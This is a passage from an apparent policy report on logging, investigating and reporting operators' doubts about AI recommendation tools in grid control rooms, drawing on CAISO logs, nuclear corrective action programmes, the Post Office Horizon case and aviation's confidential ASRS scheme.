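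The reasons belong in the control-room log. Under CAISO's *Market Operator Logging* (2026), in force since July, an entry for a manual adjustment includes the date, the first and last hour, the size in megawatts, the zone and a reason from a drop-down list. The example entry shows a 500-megawatt adjustment from hour 8 to hour 22 for "Load Forecast Error". After a year of such entries, a forecasting team could pull out every adjustment logged for that reason and look for a pattern.

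The rules on giving reasons have loosened, though. CAISO's *Market Operator Logging* (2023) called for the reason in every such entry. The 2026 version calls for it only "if available", perhaps because the request now comes from one of the grid companies in the market, so the person writing the entry is recording somebody else's judgement. It also exempts requirements that reflect ordinary daily uncertainty. In nearly every type of entry, it instructs staff to leave the resource and area fields as "Not Found" and put the names in the text. These entries are easy enough to read, but a reviewer who wants every case involving one company has to search the free text.

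The model entries vary in how much they would help an investigator. One records a problem, an action and an outcome. The five-minute dispatch calculation fails because of a single resource and falls back on an earlier result. An operator takes the resource out at 13:32, and the run for 13:50 finishes without error. The operator puts the resource back at 14:02, and the run for 14:15 also succeeds. Another entry, in the 2023 version, concerns a dispatch that would have raised transfers for Arizona Public Service (AZPS) by 531 megawatts, over a threshold of 500. The software held it for a human check. According to the entry, "Wayne at AZPS was ok with the results", and the dispatch went out. CAISO sends these cases to a root-cause team, but from an entry like this one the team would learn only who approved the result, not what he had checked.

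CAISO's market monitoring department reviews the adjustments as a group. Its *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) shows that when operators set the day-ahead target, they aimed for the 97.5th percentile of uncertainty, which should be enough in all but one case in 40, on only 4 per cent of days. In the hours when demand is highest after subtracting solar and wind, CAISO's operators added more in the hour-ahead and 15-minute markets than in the five-minute market. In most neighbouring areas, the five-minute adjustments were larger than the 15-minute ones. Perhaps CAISO's operators were securing a reserve early and giving it up once they saw they didn't need it. A reviewer would need the recorded reasons to test that explanation.

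When operators make the same correction most days, a company can build it into the software. Matsunobu, in *Adapting Probabilistic Forecasts Based on Conditions*, reports that day-ahead adjustments grew in frequency and size as California's mix of power sources changed. She treats a newer product, imbalance reserve, as their rough equivalent, and CAISO calculates the amount with a statistical method. Operators have since made less use of real-time adjustments. CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) attributes this decline, along with lower costs, to better market processes. Neither development proves that the logs caused the change, but CAISO could not have measured either trend without a record of the adjustments.

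### A worked example

In this invented example, a tool makes 200 recommendations a day, of which 2 are wrong. Operators doubt 70 per cent of the wrong ones and 3 per cent of the correct ones, and they reject every recommendation they doubt.

Doubts about wrong recommendations: 2 × 0.70 = 1.4 a day

Doubts about sound recommendations: 198 × 0.03 = 5.94 a day

Together that makes about 7.3 doubts a day, of which 1.4, or about 19 per cent, are justified. These operators catch most of the tool's errors, yet about four out of five of their doubts are mistaken, because sound recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1. With that ratio, even a small rate of doubt about sound recommendations produces more cases than a high rate of doubt about wrong ones.

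An operator's doubt is strong evidence of an error, even though the doubt is probably wrong. A recommendation picked at random has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, while one that an operator has doubted has a 19 per cent chance. Reviewers who see one unfounded doubt after another may start closing them without a proper look, and could then miss the errors that about one doubt in five reveals. If each doubt takes 20 minutes to review, somebody needs to have nearly two and a half hours a day for the work.

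The operators also accept 0.6 wrong recommendations a day, or about 18 a month, which a review of refusals will never find. Reviewers could check accepted recommendations at random, but they would have to look at about 320 to find one error, which would take about a month at ten a day. Random checks are still one of the few ways to discover errors that operators consistently miss. Automatic checks of forecasts against later measurements would find some of these errors with less work.

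Managers may be tempted to skip all this and watch the override rate, the share of recommendations that operators refuse. In the example it is 3.7 per cent. Let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong ones that operators refuse and *f* the share of sound ones that they refuse. Then:

override rate = w × d + (1 − w) × f

One measured number cannot determine three unknown ones. The second control room in this table has a tool that is wrong three times as often, and operators who judge it better:

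| | First control room | Second control room |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations a day, out of 200 | 2 | 6 |
| Share of wrong ones refused | 70% | 90% |
| Share of sound ones refused | 3% | 1% |
| Refusals a day | 7.34 | 7.34 |
| Share of refusals that are justified | 19% | 74% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted a day | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The two companies have the same override rate, so a manager comparing the rates would not see that the second urgently needs a better tool, while the first might get more from training its staff. A third control room, where operators accept every recommendation without checking it, would have an override rate of zero and could easily look like the best of the three.

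The share of justified refusals can also mislead. Suppose the supplier improves the first tool until it makes one error in 1,000 recommendations, and the operators judge as they did before. They would then raise about 6.1 doubts a day, of which only 2 per cent would be justified, because there would be fewer errors to catch. To judge either the tool or the operators, a company needs to know how many refused and how many accepted recommendations were wrong, which requires outcomes for both.

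The example also shows why a tool should not adjust itself whenever someone refuses its advice. In the first control room, it would receive about four bad corrections for every good one.

### What records cost and what they miss

The seven entries a day will probably come in clusters, though they would be little work if spread evenly. A disturbance can produce alarms, new recommendations and refusals within the same few minutes, when the operator has the least attention to spare. Filling in a form with nine compulsory fields would then take attention away from the grid. It could also discourage operators from refusing, since accepting the recommendation would be the only choice without paperwork.

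Software can automatically record the time, version, inputs, output and confidence, and it can usually detect what the operator did next. The operator then only has to add the reason. During an emergency, one click may be enough, with free text added afterward. A code for "no time to explain" is better than a false reason. The system should store the time an entry was written separately from the time of the event. Doing so would have settled the uncertainty about the FirstEnergy operator's log entry in 2003.

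It also helps if operators give their reasons before they know the outcome. Someone who refused a plan on a vague suspicion may remember that suspicion as a firm judgement once events have proved them right. An operator who had good grounds for refusing may also come to describe the decision as a mistake because nothing went wrong that evening.

Detailed records make it easy to rank operators, but the worked example shows that rankings could be unfair. An operator who mostly works windy nights may face more wrong forecasts than a colleague on weekday mornings, and so refuse more of them. A ranking by override rate would count this against the first operator, and operators could improve their rank by accepting more forecasts. A company that wants operators to give honest reasons could keep names out of the performance figures and let only the people investigating a case see who was on shift.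 Staff may still fear surveillance despite these rules.

The records need protection from outsiders too. CISA and its partners warn that network diagrams and other engineering data are highly valuable to attackers, and that process measurements can reveal how a company operates. A saved snapshot of the grid may contain both. The company may therefore have to remove details before it sends a case to the tool's supplier, including some the supplier may need to reproduce the error.

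The outcome is the hardest item to fill in, because nobody can observe what a refused action would have done. Forecasts are easier, since staff can compare the predicted wind with the actual wind whatever the operator decided. But suppose a switching plan is meant to protect against the loss of a line, and the chance of losing that line on a given evening is 1 in 500. An operator who wrongly refuses the plan will see no harm 499 times out of 500, so reviewers who judge by events alone would approve nearly every wrong refusal.

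They can instead load the saved snapshot into a study program, remove the line and compare the recommended plan with what the operator did. Even then there may be no single right answer. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) worked with an early prototype that uses a neural network to recommend responses to possible grid failures. Operators can usually deal with such a failure in more than one way, so instead of marking each response right or wrong, the researchers scored the time it took, the amount of switching and generation change it required, and how far it left equipment outside its limits. They tried the method on only one pilot participant, so the study doesn't establish how operators behave.

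Scores like these would let a reviewer say that an operator's alternative was safe but slower, or cheaper but closer to a limit. But if the study program uses the same wrong breaker position as the AI tool, the only evidence supporting the operator may be the free-text line recording what the crew said on the phone.

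## Reporting inside the company and to the supplier

The operator in the invented case of line 12 has refused a switching plan because of an open breaker and recorded why. Somebody now has to find out why the tool went wrong, decide whether operators can keep using it, and get it repaired. These tasks usually fall to different people, and some of them may work for another company.

### Who can decide what

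Infrastructure companies divide authority over their software in different ways. The division below would suit most AI tools that only make recommendations.

| Who receives the report | What they can decide | What they need others for |
|---|---|---|
| Shift supervisor | Stop using the tool for the shift, warn the next shift, call an engineer | Finding the cause |
| Software support engineers | Correct an input or the grid model, restart the tool, go back to an earlier version | Judging whether the shift can manage without the tool |
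| Safety or human-performance staff | Open an investigation, compare cases from different shifts | Changing the software |
| Owner of the tool, usually a manager | Restrict or suspend it for everyone, pay for repairs, approve its return | Changing a model that belongs to the supplier |
| Supplier | Repair the model, warn other customers | Judging what the fault could do to this particular grid |

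The support engineers are often the first people who can explain a strange result. At the Bonneville Power Administration (2021), which runs much of the high-voltage grid in the US Northwest, they look after state estimation, the exchange of data with other control centres and the training simulators. They need to know power engineering, programming and how the supplier has set up the software. If a data science team or the supplier runs an AI tool, it may fall outside the support engineers' job, and the supervisor may then have nobody to call at night.

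Human-performance staff study why people make mistakes at work. ReliabilityFirst oversees compliance with grid standards in part of the eastern United States, and its *Human Performance* describes three types of error: slips in a practised skill, misapplied rules and missing knowledge. ReliabilityFirst's reviewers often trace the risk back to the design of a system or to the organisation. This habit is useful when an operator reports a doubt about AI, because an investigation that starts by classifying the operator's error may never examine the tool.

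Grid companies have long investigated their own incidents. *Incident Investigation and Reporting* (Beare and Lutterodt, 2003) sets out a model procedure based on the practice of 14 US utilities. It covers routine operating incidents and human errors, especially in switching, which the operations department investigates itself. A justified refusal of an AI recommendation does not fit easily into such a procedure, because no incident has happened and the person involved did nothing wrong. A company would probably have to add it as a type of near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

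The power to suspend the tool matters most while the cause is still unknown. A supervisor who has to wake the tool's owner and prove a fault will often leave the tool running until morning, so it makes more sense to let the supervisor suspend it on suspicion and require the owner's approval to restart it. The owner shouldn't give that approval alone, because a manager with a goal of high use, such as Swissgrid has for its Optimizer, has an interest in finding nothing wrong. A senior operator or an engineer from another team could also sign.

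Suspending a tool can also do harm. If an alarm assistant has been condensing 1,000 alarms an hour, switching it off leaves the shift with all 1,000. The company therefore needs to work out beforehand how many people it takes to run the grid without each tool, and whether the supervisor can reach them.

### The nuclear corrective action programme

US nuclear plants have the most developed system for handling internal reports. A corrective action programme logs every reported problem, ranks it, assigns it to someone and tracks it until it is fixed. It deals mainly with conventional equipment, procedures and human error. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Problem Identification and Resolution* (2026), the instructions its inspectors have followed since September, sets out what a good programme does at each stage.

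The process starts with a condition report, which any employee can write. The threshold is deliberately low, and *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, gives examples ranging from a cracked sidewalk to conditions that could make the plant unsafe. NRC inspectors ask staff whether contractors and security officers can also enter problems, whether a supervisor has to approve entries, and whether needing approval affects what people report. If a problem could affect a safety system, someone has to tell the control-room operators promptly so they can judge whether the system still works. A department that reports very little may attract extra attention, because its staff may be setting the threshold too high.

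Plants then rank the problem by its potential as well as actual consequences, so a fault that did no harm can still rank high. A failure, defect or deviation that matters for safety is a "condition adverse to quality", and the worst are "significant". The company must find the root cause of a significant condition and prevent it from recurring, while a minor one may need only a repair.

The person assigned to the case looks for the cause and for other places where the same problem may exist, which the industry calls the extent of condition. If one valve has the wrong seal, for example, the engineer checks the other valves from that delivery. The company then schedules the correction. If it postpones the work, it has to assess the risk of waiting and may need a temporary safeguard.

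After the repair in a significant case, somebody has to confirm that the work fixed the original problem, and later carry out an effectiveness review to see whether the measures to prevent a recurrence worked. If they did not, the company has to develop new ones. NRC inspectors ask employees whether they hear back after reporting a problem, whether the feedback satisfies them, and whether they think reporting is worth the time.

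Plants also look for patterns among reports that seem minor individually. Inspectors examine repeated decisions to accept a defective part "as is" and workarounds, which are unofficial adjustments operators make to cope with a fault. An operator who adds a little reserve every night because the AI forecast runs low is using a workaround, and in a nuclear plant that habit would be worth a condition report.

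The programme works only if staff believe in it. The research reactor at the NIST Center for Neutron Research in Maryland had to rebuild its programme after an incident in February 2021. According to NCNR (2022), the old one was ineffective and poorly implemented, and its failure led the workforce to see such a programme as "a paperwork exercise" at best. The centre also said it lacked the resources for a programme on the scale of a power plant's. A small waterworks would have the same difficulty, and might do better with one shared list that a named person reviews every week.

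Large plants have the opposite problem of too many entries. The Utilities Service Alliance, a group of nuclear companies, describes changes that limit the programme to conditions adverse to quality and send everything else to ordinary maintenance or other processes. The Prairie Island plant cut its backlog by 90 per cent, and Hope Creek halved its root cause evaluations. These changes may well have freed people to work on serious problems, but a smaller backlog doesn't prove that repairs improved. An operator's vague doubt about an AI forecast is also the sort of report that would end up in a process with weaker tracking.

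Outside scrutiny of these programmes fell in 2026. Under the earlier inspection procedure (NRC, 2023), a team spent about 250 hours at each site every two years. Under the new one, a team spends 64 to 81 hours every three years, so the yearly average falls from about 125 hours to between 21 and 27. Inspectors still spend 90 to 110 hours a year at each site following up seven to nine selected issues. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the cut in all baseline inspections at 38 per cent, including planned changes to security inspections, and justifies it by the industry's improved performance. Companies that copy the nuclear model would be copying one that developed under much heavier inspection than it now receives.

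### Routes for staff who distrust the process

Some employees won't use the ordinary process because their manager runs it or is the subject of the complaint. Many US nuclear plants therefore have an employee concerns programme, which takes reports in confidence and handles them independently of line management. An operator who objects to a target for accepting AI recommendations could use the programme without first going to the manager who set the target.

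Confidentiality is hard to keep in a small control room. If three people were on shift and only one refused a plan for line 12, any engineer who sees the details can guess who complained. The programme's staff could ask for all disputed recommendations from the past month, so that nobody can tell which one prompted the request. They would still need a technical expert, preferably someone who neither built the tool nor reports to its owner.

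A plant can have such a programme and still have employees who are afraid to speak. The NRC tells its inspectors to look for retaliation, staff who avoid raising problems because they are already overworked, and earlier reports that led to nothing. Before the 2026 changes, the NRC told inspection teams to document whether anything made staff reluctant to raise concerns. Under the 2026 procedure, inspectors still conduct interviews on the subject and may choose it as a topic for an annual sample.

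The NRC also has two procedures for dissent among its own employees, which a grid company could adapt. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), an employee can file a non-concurrence against a position still under review, or a differing professional opinion against one the agency has already adopted. In a grid company, an engineer could use the first to object before an AI tool goes into service, and an operator could use the second to challenge a rule on its use.

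Under the NRC (2020) rules, the manager one level above the person signing the disputed document decides a non-concurrence. The signer therefore doesn't make the decision, but it stays in the same chain of command. Under the NRC directive on differing professional opinions, as it stood before the 2026 changes, using the procedure doesn't affect an employee's separate right to go to the agency's inspector general or to Congress.

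These procedures can bring a disagreement to the people who make the final decision. In one paper, NRC staff asked the agency's commissioners to approve inspection cuts and noted that an employee had filed a non-concurrence about how inspectors screen out minor problems.

In March 2026 the NRC shortened the deadlines, following a 2024 law and a 2025 executive order. Non-concurrences had taken 59 business days, and the new target is 11 to 15. The target for differing professional opinions fell from 135 business days, which the agency had not always met, to between 11 and 21. The NRC now uses a screening tool to rank each case by its importance for safety, and checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue. The people assigned to a case work on nothing else until it is finished.

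A faster answer could encourage employees to report when they would otherwise expect to wait half a year. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 days, but that is a very small sample, and their speed doesn't show whether the answers were right. Early ranking is also a problem when people disagree about how dangerous something is, because a low rank largely settles the disagreement before anyone has investigated it. The NRC receives about ten such cases a year or fewer, so it could probably have a second person check every low ranking.

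### Following one doubt to the end

Suppose the company in the line 12 case runs a corrective action programme for its AI tools. The operator's entry goes into the programme without a supervisor's approval. The morning reviewer ranks the entry as significant because accepting the plan would have overloaded line 14.

An engineer first tries to reproduce the output. She loads the snapshot from 02:14 into the same version of the tool, with the same grid model, and gets the same plan to move 80 megawatts onto line 12. She then changes only the breaker position, from closed to open, and the tool no longer proposes the plan. The bad recommendation therefore depended on a data fault. If the tool had still proposed the plan with the correct breaker position, she would have looked for a fault in its model, its limits or its search method.

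Repairing the signal and closing the case would leave a design fault in place. The snapshot shows that the meter on line 12 was reading zero while the breaker signal showed the line as connected. The state estimator had marked the two readings as inconsistent, but the AI tool never used that mark. The tool could therefore produce another bad plan wherever a breaker signal fails.

The engineer searches the records for refusals with the reason "wrong input data" and finds two more, at other substations. In both cases somebody repaired the signal but didn't investigate further. With three cases, the tool's owner has good reason to restrict its use. Until the supplier changes the software, operators may not accept a plan that uses a line with inconsistent readings unless someone has confirmed the breaker position by telephone. The owner doesn't suspend the whole tool, because the engineer has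 found no fault in plans based on consistent data. If the three cases had nothing in common, a full suspension would be easier to justify.

The supplier's new version then has to withhold the plan in all three saved cases, including the versions with the false signal. The engineer also tests the opposite error, a closed breaker that the signal shows as open. Finally, she runs several hundred ordinary snapshots to make sure the new check doesn't block sound plans. Three months later, someone outside her team looks for new refusals of the same kind and checks that operators are still using the tool where it works.

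The engineer should tell the operator when she confirms the fault, when the restriction starts and when the new version passes. An operator who turns out to be mistaken also needs an answer, with the evidence, because "closed, no action" gives no reason to report the next doubt. Other shifts can also learn from the case. One utility that Beare and Lutterodt surveyed had "Professor Switchright" deliver incident reports to everyone in substation operations.

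### When nobody can reproduce the fault

The engineer will often run the saved case and get a good answer because an input is missing, the model has changed or the tool's answers vary. That doesn't show that the operator was wrong.

Repeated runs help only if the engineer does enough of them. If a fault appears in a share *q* of runs, and each run is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no fault in *n* runs is:

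(1 − q)ⁿ

If a fault appears in 2 per cent of runs, there is a 36 per cent chance that 50 runs in a row will be clean. It takes 149 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. If the original input is missing, even a thousand clean runs may only show that the tool works under other conditions.

If the fault has been reproduced, the owner can restrict the tool in the situations where the fault occurs. Otherwise, nobody knows what those situations are, so the owner has to base the restriction on the harm a mistake could cause. The owner might let operators keep using the tool for plans that are easy to reverse, but require a second person's approval for plans that could cut off a hospital.

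The calculation for refusing a single recommendation also works for suspending a tool. Suppose that using a faulty tool for another month would cause €100,000 of expected harm, and suspending a sound one would waste €10,000. The owner should suspend the tool if the chance of a real fault is above 10,000 / 110,000, or about 9 per cent. A single credible report may be enough to raise the chance above that level, even without proof. If suspending a sound tool would also waste €100,000, the chance of a fault would need to be above 50 per cent.

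The case should then stay open as "not reproduced", with a review date and extra logging until then. The NRC expects nuclear plants to follow their programme's rules when an evaluation of a more significant event can't determine the cause, and its inspectors treat repeated failures to do so as a weakness. With the case still open, a second similar report would lead the engineer back to the first. If she had closed the first as "operator error", she might not find it, or might count it as evidence that operators misunderstand the tool.

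### Software that sorts the reports

A low reporting threshold means staff have many reports to read. According to R&D World's *Machine Intelligence for Review and Analysis of Condition Logs and Entries (MIRACLE)*, dozens of people at each nuclear plant review hundreds of condition reports a week. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and notes that people's judgements are subjective. EPRI has published guidance on automating the work, with contributions from several nuclear companies.

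MIRACLE, software from Idaho National Laboratory, learns from a plant's past reports to predict whether a new report describes a condition adverse to quality. It reads the report's free text and other fields, and can also sort reports by importance. Each prediction carries a confidence score, so a plant could let the software handle the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to people (Idaho National Laboratory, *MIRACLE*). The laboratory expects the software to save a plant the equivalent of several full-time staff. A safety manager would also want to know how many serious reports the software ranks as minor.

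Overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. In this invented example, a plant receives 300 reports in a week, of which 6 are significant:

| | Program that calls every report minor | Program that tries to find the significant ones |
|---|---|---|
| Significant reports found, out of 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Minor reports wrongly flagged, out of 294 | 0 | 15 |
| Overall accuracy | 98% | 95% |

The useless program has the higher accuracy. The other one flags 20 reports for people to read, but it misses one significant report a week. If reviewers also read 30 of the remaining 280 at random, they have only about an 11 per cent chance of finding the missed report.

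Such a program is especially likely to misjudge reports of doubts about AI tools. It learns from past reports, and most plants and grid companies have few about AI. Reviewers may have ranked those few low because they assumed that the operator had misunderstood the tool. A report such as "advice seemed odd, didn't follow it" also gives the program very little information, whereas "pump leaking onto floor" resembles thousands of earlier reports.

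The risk is greater if one language model both advises the operators and sorts their reports. A model that relies on a false explanation when it recommends a plan may rely on it again when it ranks a report about that plan. An infrastructure company can avoid this with little extra work by sending every report about an AI tool to a person, including reports about the sorting program. In the control room with 200 recommendations a day, that would mean about seven reports.

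In *CAP Automation and Informed Inspection Preparation Project*, Alvey, Al Rashdan and Hodges suggested that the NRC could pilot similar software. It might help inspectors find patterns that a plant has overlooked. But if a plant and its inspectors both rely on programs trained on the same past rankings, both may overlook the same reports, so inspectors would still need to pick some cases by hand.

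### The supplier's part

If the company bought the tool, the supplier may be the only one able to repair the model. The supplier can also combine reports from many customers. If a fault occurs once every 400 days at each of 20 grid companies, each company sees it less than once a year and may attribute it to bad luck. The supplier could see a case about every 20 days if all of them reported it.

NERC has called on suppliers to share information about faults with all their customers. Its mandatory reliability standards don't require this, so much depends on each contract. The contract terms in the table are illustrative.

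| Subject | A term that helps | A term that hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | The supplier tells every customer about a serious fault within a fixed time | The supplier decides case by case whom to tell |
| Confidentiality | Customers may discuss faults with one another and with safety bodies | Customers need permission to discuss how the tool performs |
| Evidence | The customer can export all inputs, outputs and version details | The supplier keeps the logs and deletes them after a month |
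| Unreproduced faults | The supplier has to investigate from the records | The supplier need act only on faults that it can reproduce |
| Updates | The customer gets notice and can go back to the old version | The supplier can change the model at any time |
| Suspension | The customer can stop using the tool without a penalty | A discount depends on how much the customer uses it |

Suppliers have understandable reasons to resist some of these terms. A warning to 20 customers may look like an admission of liability, and an early one may turn out to be wrong. Customers also have network details to protect. Both sides could agree on a short notice that gives the version, the conditions and the safe workaround but omits the customer's name and network details. The supplier can send it before anyone has established the cause.

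Nuclear power relies less on goodwill, because a US regulation called Part 21 requires plants and their suppliers to report defects in safety-related parts that could create a substantial safety hazard. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission check that plants enter possible cases in their corrective action programmes. When they review a possible supplier fault, they also send the supplier's name and a short description to colleagues who inspect suppliers. Plants must also consider problems found elsewhere and act on the Part 21 reports that apply to them. If a similar duty covered AI tools in grid control rooms, one operator's report of a doubt could lead to a warning for other companies that use the same tool.

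### The Post Office Horizon case

The British Post Office's Horizon system shows how badly a company and its supplier can treat reports of software faults. Horizon was conventional accounting software used in post office branches, so the case involved neither AI nor a control room. Most of the people who reported its faults were postmasters, who ran the branches under contract and were personally liable for money missing from their accounts. They therefore had much more to lose than an operator who disputes a recommendation.

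The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew before Horizon was introduced in 1999 that it could show losses that had never happened. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as it was in use. Some senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the first version could make such errors. But for practical purposes, the Post Office maintained for as long as that version was in use that Horizon's data was always accurate. It prosecuted postmasters and others based on that data until 2013. Many hundreds of people were wrongly convicted in the United Kingdom, including in cases that other prosecutors brought, and many thousands were wrongly held responsible for losses.

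In its closing statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the Post Office said its people had believed that Horizon had no bugs and that any problems came from user error or dishonesty. On that assumption, a postmaster's complaint about a false loss counted as evidence against the postmaster, and a hundred complaints would have looked like a hundred careless or dishonest postmasters. Under a corrective action programme, staff would have treated those complaints as a pattern and examined the software.

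The Post Office was also demanding the missing money from the people who reported the faults. If it accepted that one loss was false, it would have to doubt its other claims and the prosecutions it had brought over many years. An infrastructure company has a milder version of this conflict of interest when the manager who chose an AI tool decides whether complaints about it are justified.

The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) eventually listed the faults and the years in which they occurred. A later report by Fujitsu describes how people spotted each of the 29 faults the judge identified, what they did about it and what effect it had. One entry covers faults that earlier fixes had introduced, which is a good reason to retest a repaired tool on more than the case that prompted the repair.

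The inquiry has not yet published its detailed account of who knew about which faults and what they did with the reports. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, wrote in July that the five remaining volumes were some months from being ready. The findings so far establish that people at both companies knew of errors, but not yet where each warning stopped. A court examined the software only after about 555 claimants sued, and the judgment came some 20 years after the first complaints.

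## Confidential reporting to an outside body

Even a company that handles an operator's report well may keep the result to itself. In the autumn of 1974, a US airline crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to that accident. ASRS takes reports from people throughout US aviation and removes names before passing on the warnings.

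ASRS is confidential rather than anonymous, so the receiver knows who sent a report but tells no one else. An anonymous report may feel safer to send, but nobody can ask the sender questions. California legislators considered this in 2016 when they debated a similar scheme for utilities, and the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Commerce's *Bill Analysis* (2016) cites the psychologist James Reason in favour of confidentiality. Follow-up questions would be especially useful for doubts about AI, because a short report may leave out the software version or the tool's exact output.

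### How ASRS handles a report

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers, drone operators and members of the public can all report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets out the terms in its circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). Reports can cover potential as well as actual deficiencies, so a pilot can report a confusing chart before it has misled anybody.

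The FAA pays for the scheme, but NASA, the US space agency, receives the reports because it has no power to punish pilots. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the scheme. The airline pilots' union had insisted on this arrangement from the start. In another AOPA account, it told the FAA that "you cannot be the recipient of the information."

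NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how NASA handles each report. The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts read the report within five working days. The staff are mainly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can usually tell whether a report describes something unusual. NASA sends reports of accidents or crimes to the authorities with the reporters' names still on them. It can also send out warnings about urgent hazards without naming the reporter. When several people report the same event, the analysts combine their accounts into one record.

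An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details. NASA then removes everything that could identify the people involved, returns the strip to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. Reports selected for full analysis go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals. These steps in effect make a confidential report anonymous. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the scheme's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

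The drawback is that NASA can't go back to the reporter later. This hardly matters for a badly painted taxiway, which anyone can inspect, but an engineer trying to reproduce an AI tool's fault a month later may need a detail that only the operator knew. A scheme for control rooms could keep the reporter's name until the supplier has finished investigating, but an employer or a court could then demand it.

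NASA can't order anyone to correct a hazard either. It sends time-critical warnings as alert bulletins and less urgent ones as "For Your Information" notices, and discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. In 2023, one notice led the FAA to discover that an aeronautical chart and the controllers' own chart gave different directions for the same holding pattern. The FAA office responsible promised a correction. Similarly, FirstEnergy and its neighbours had different limits for the Sammis–Star line in 2003, and the mismatch surfaced only during the emergency.

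### What the protection covers

The FAA may not use an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action unless it concerns an accident or a crime. It can still act on evidence from another source, such as a complaint from a controller. In that case it may formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will impose no fine and suspend no licence if all of these conditions hold:

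- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person lacked the necessary qualifications or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip serves as proof of the last condition. Many air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

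Because of these exclusions, "no-blame" is a slightly misleading name for such schemes. The Global Aviation Information Network, a joint initiative of industry and governments, argued in *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) that employees themselves would not find a blanket amnesty credible. Reason estimates in the foreword that aviation organisations judge as culpable only about 10 per cent of the actions that contribute to bad events, so most people should have little to fear from the exclusions.

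The FAA's waiver would do less for a grid operator who doubts an AI recommendation than for someone in aviation. It protects people from a regulator that can take away their licence, but North American grid standards place most of their duties on companies. An operator who refuses a recommendation has usually broken no rule. The more likely threat is an employer who resents the report, and the FAA's circular does not restrain employers. A grid scheme that copied the circular's wording could therefore leave operators unprotected from their employers.

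### How many reports arrive, and from where

ASRS began with about 400 reports a month. It now generally receives more than 10,000, and its total has passed 2.3 million. February 2026 was a slower month, with 8,846 reports. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of them, while controllers sent 266, mechanics 260 and dispatchers 233. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, and has issued about one for every 280 reports since the scheme began.

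Most ASRS reports reach the airline first. NASA expects about 126,000 reports a year, according to the *Supporting Statement* it prepared in 2025 to renew its permission to collect the data. Airlines forward 107,100 of those, or 85 per cent, from their own reporting programmes, and people send the other 18,900 or so to NASA themselves. ASRS therefore mainly combines what separate companies already know, and less often protects someone who would rather not tell the company.

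Infrastructure companies could divide the work in the same way. The engineer who confirmed the fault in the line 12 case could forward her findings to a shared database, and an operator whose company ignored a report could send it there directly. Forwarded cases would probably be more useful for repairing the tool, because they would include test results. Operators' own reports would show which companies were not investigating.

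The same document puts the cost of processing ASRS reports at about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 each. NASA's railway scheme costs about the same in total but receives only 4,000 reports a year, so each one costs about $750. Labour accounts for almost all of the cost. A grid scheme would need analysts who understand power systems even if it received few reports, so it would probably look expensive per report.

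### Rail, offshore and structural engineering

The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) covers US railroads that have signed an agreement with the Federal Railroad Administration. NASA receives and de-identifies the reports. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Bill Analysis* (2016) explains that they then go to a team of labour, management and regulatory staff. People who know the railway can therefore discuss the cause without knowing who made the report. NASA lists protection from "employment action" among the safeguards of its two schemes. This protection presumably comes from the railroad agreements, since the aviation circular does not mention it. The railroad scheme would therefore be the more useful model for a control-room operator.

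Britain's railway scheme, CIRAS, passes the concern to the company responsible without the reporter's name and asks for a response. SafeOCS, which covers offshore oil and gas in the United States, sends reports to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, a federal statistical agency. Confidentiality law for official statistics bars the bureau from sharing identifiable data with the offshore regulator.

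| Scheme | Who receives the report | Scope | Main protection | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA | US aviation | Limits on enforcement and penalties | Alerts, newsletter, public database |
| C3RS | NASA | Participating US railroads | Agreements with each railroad | Cases for a joint review team |
| CIRAS | Independent railway-industry service | Mainly UK rail | Company does not learn the name | Company's response, shared lessons |
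| SafeOCS | Federal statistical agency | US offshore oil and gas | Statistical confidentiality law | Combined data and trends |
| CROSS | Body owned by engineering institutions | UK structural and fire safety | Publication without names | Published reports with safety advice |

The closest parallel to reporting doubts about software comes from structural engineering. *What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025) describes a scheme that takes confidential reports from professionals and publishes them anonymously. Engineering institutions own the company that runs CROSS. According to ICE's *CROSS-UK*, the Building Safety Regulator appointed CROSS in 2025 to run the official voluntary reporting system for building safety until at least 2028, but CROSS remains independent of the regulator. A regulator can evidently endorse a scheme without receiving the reports itself.

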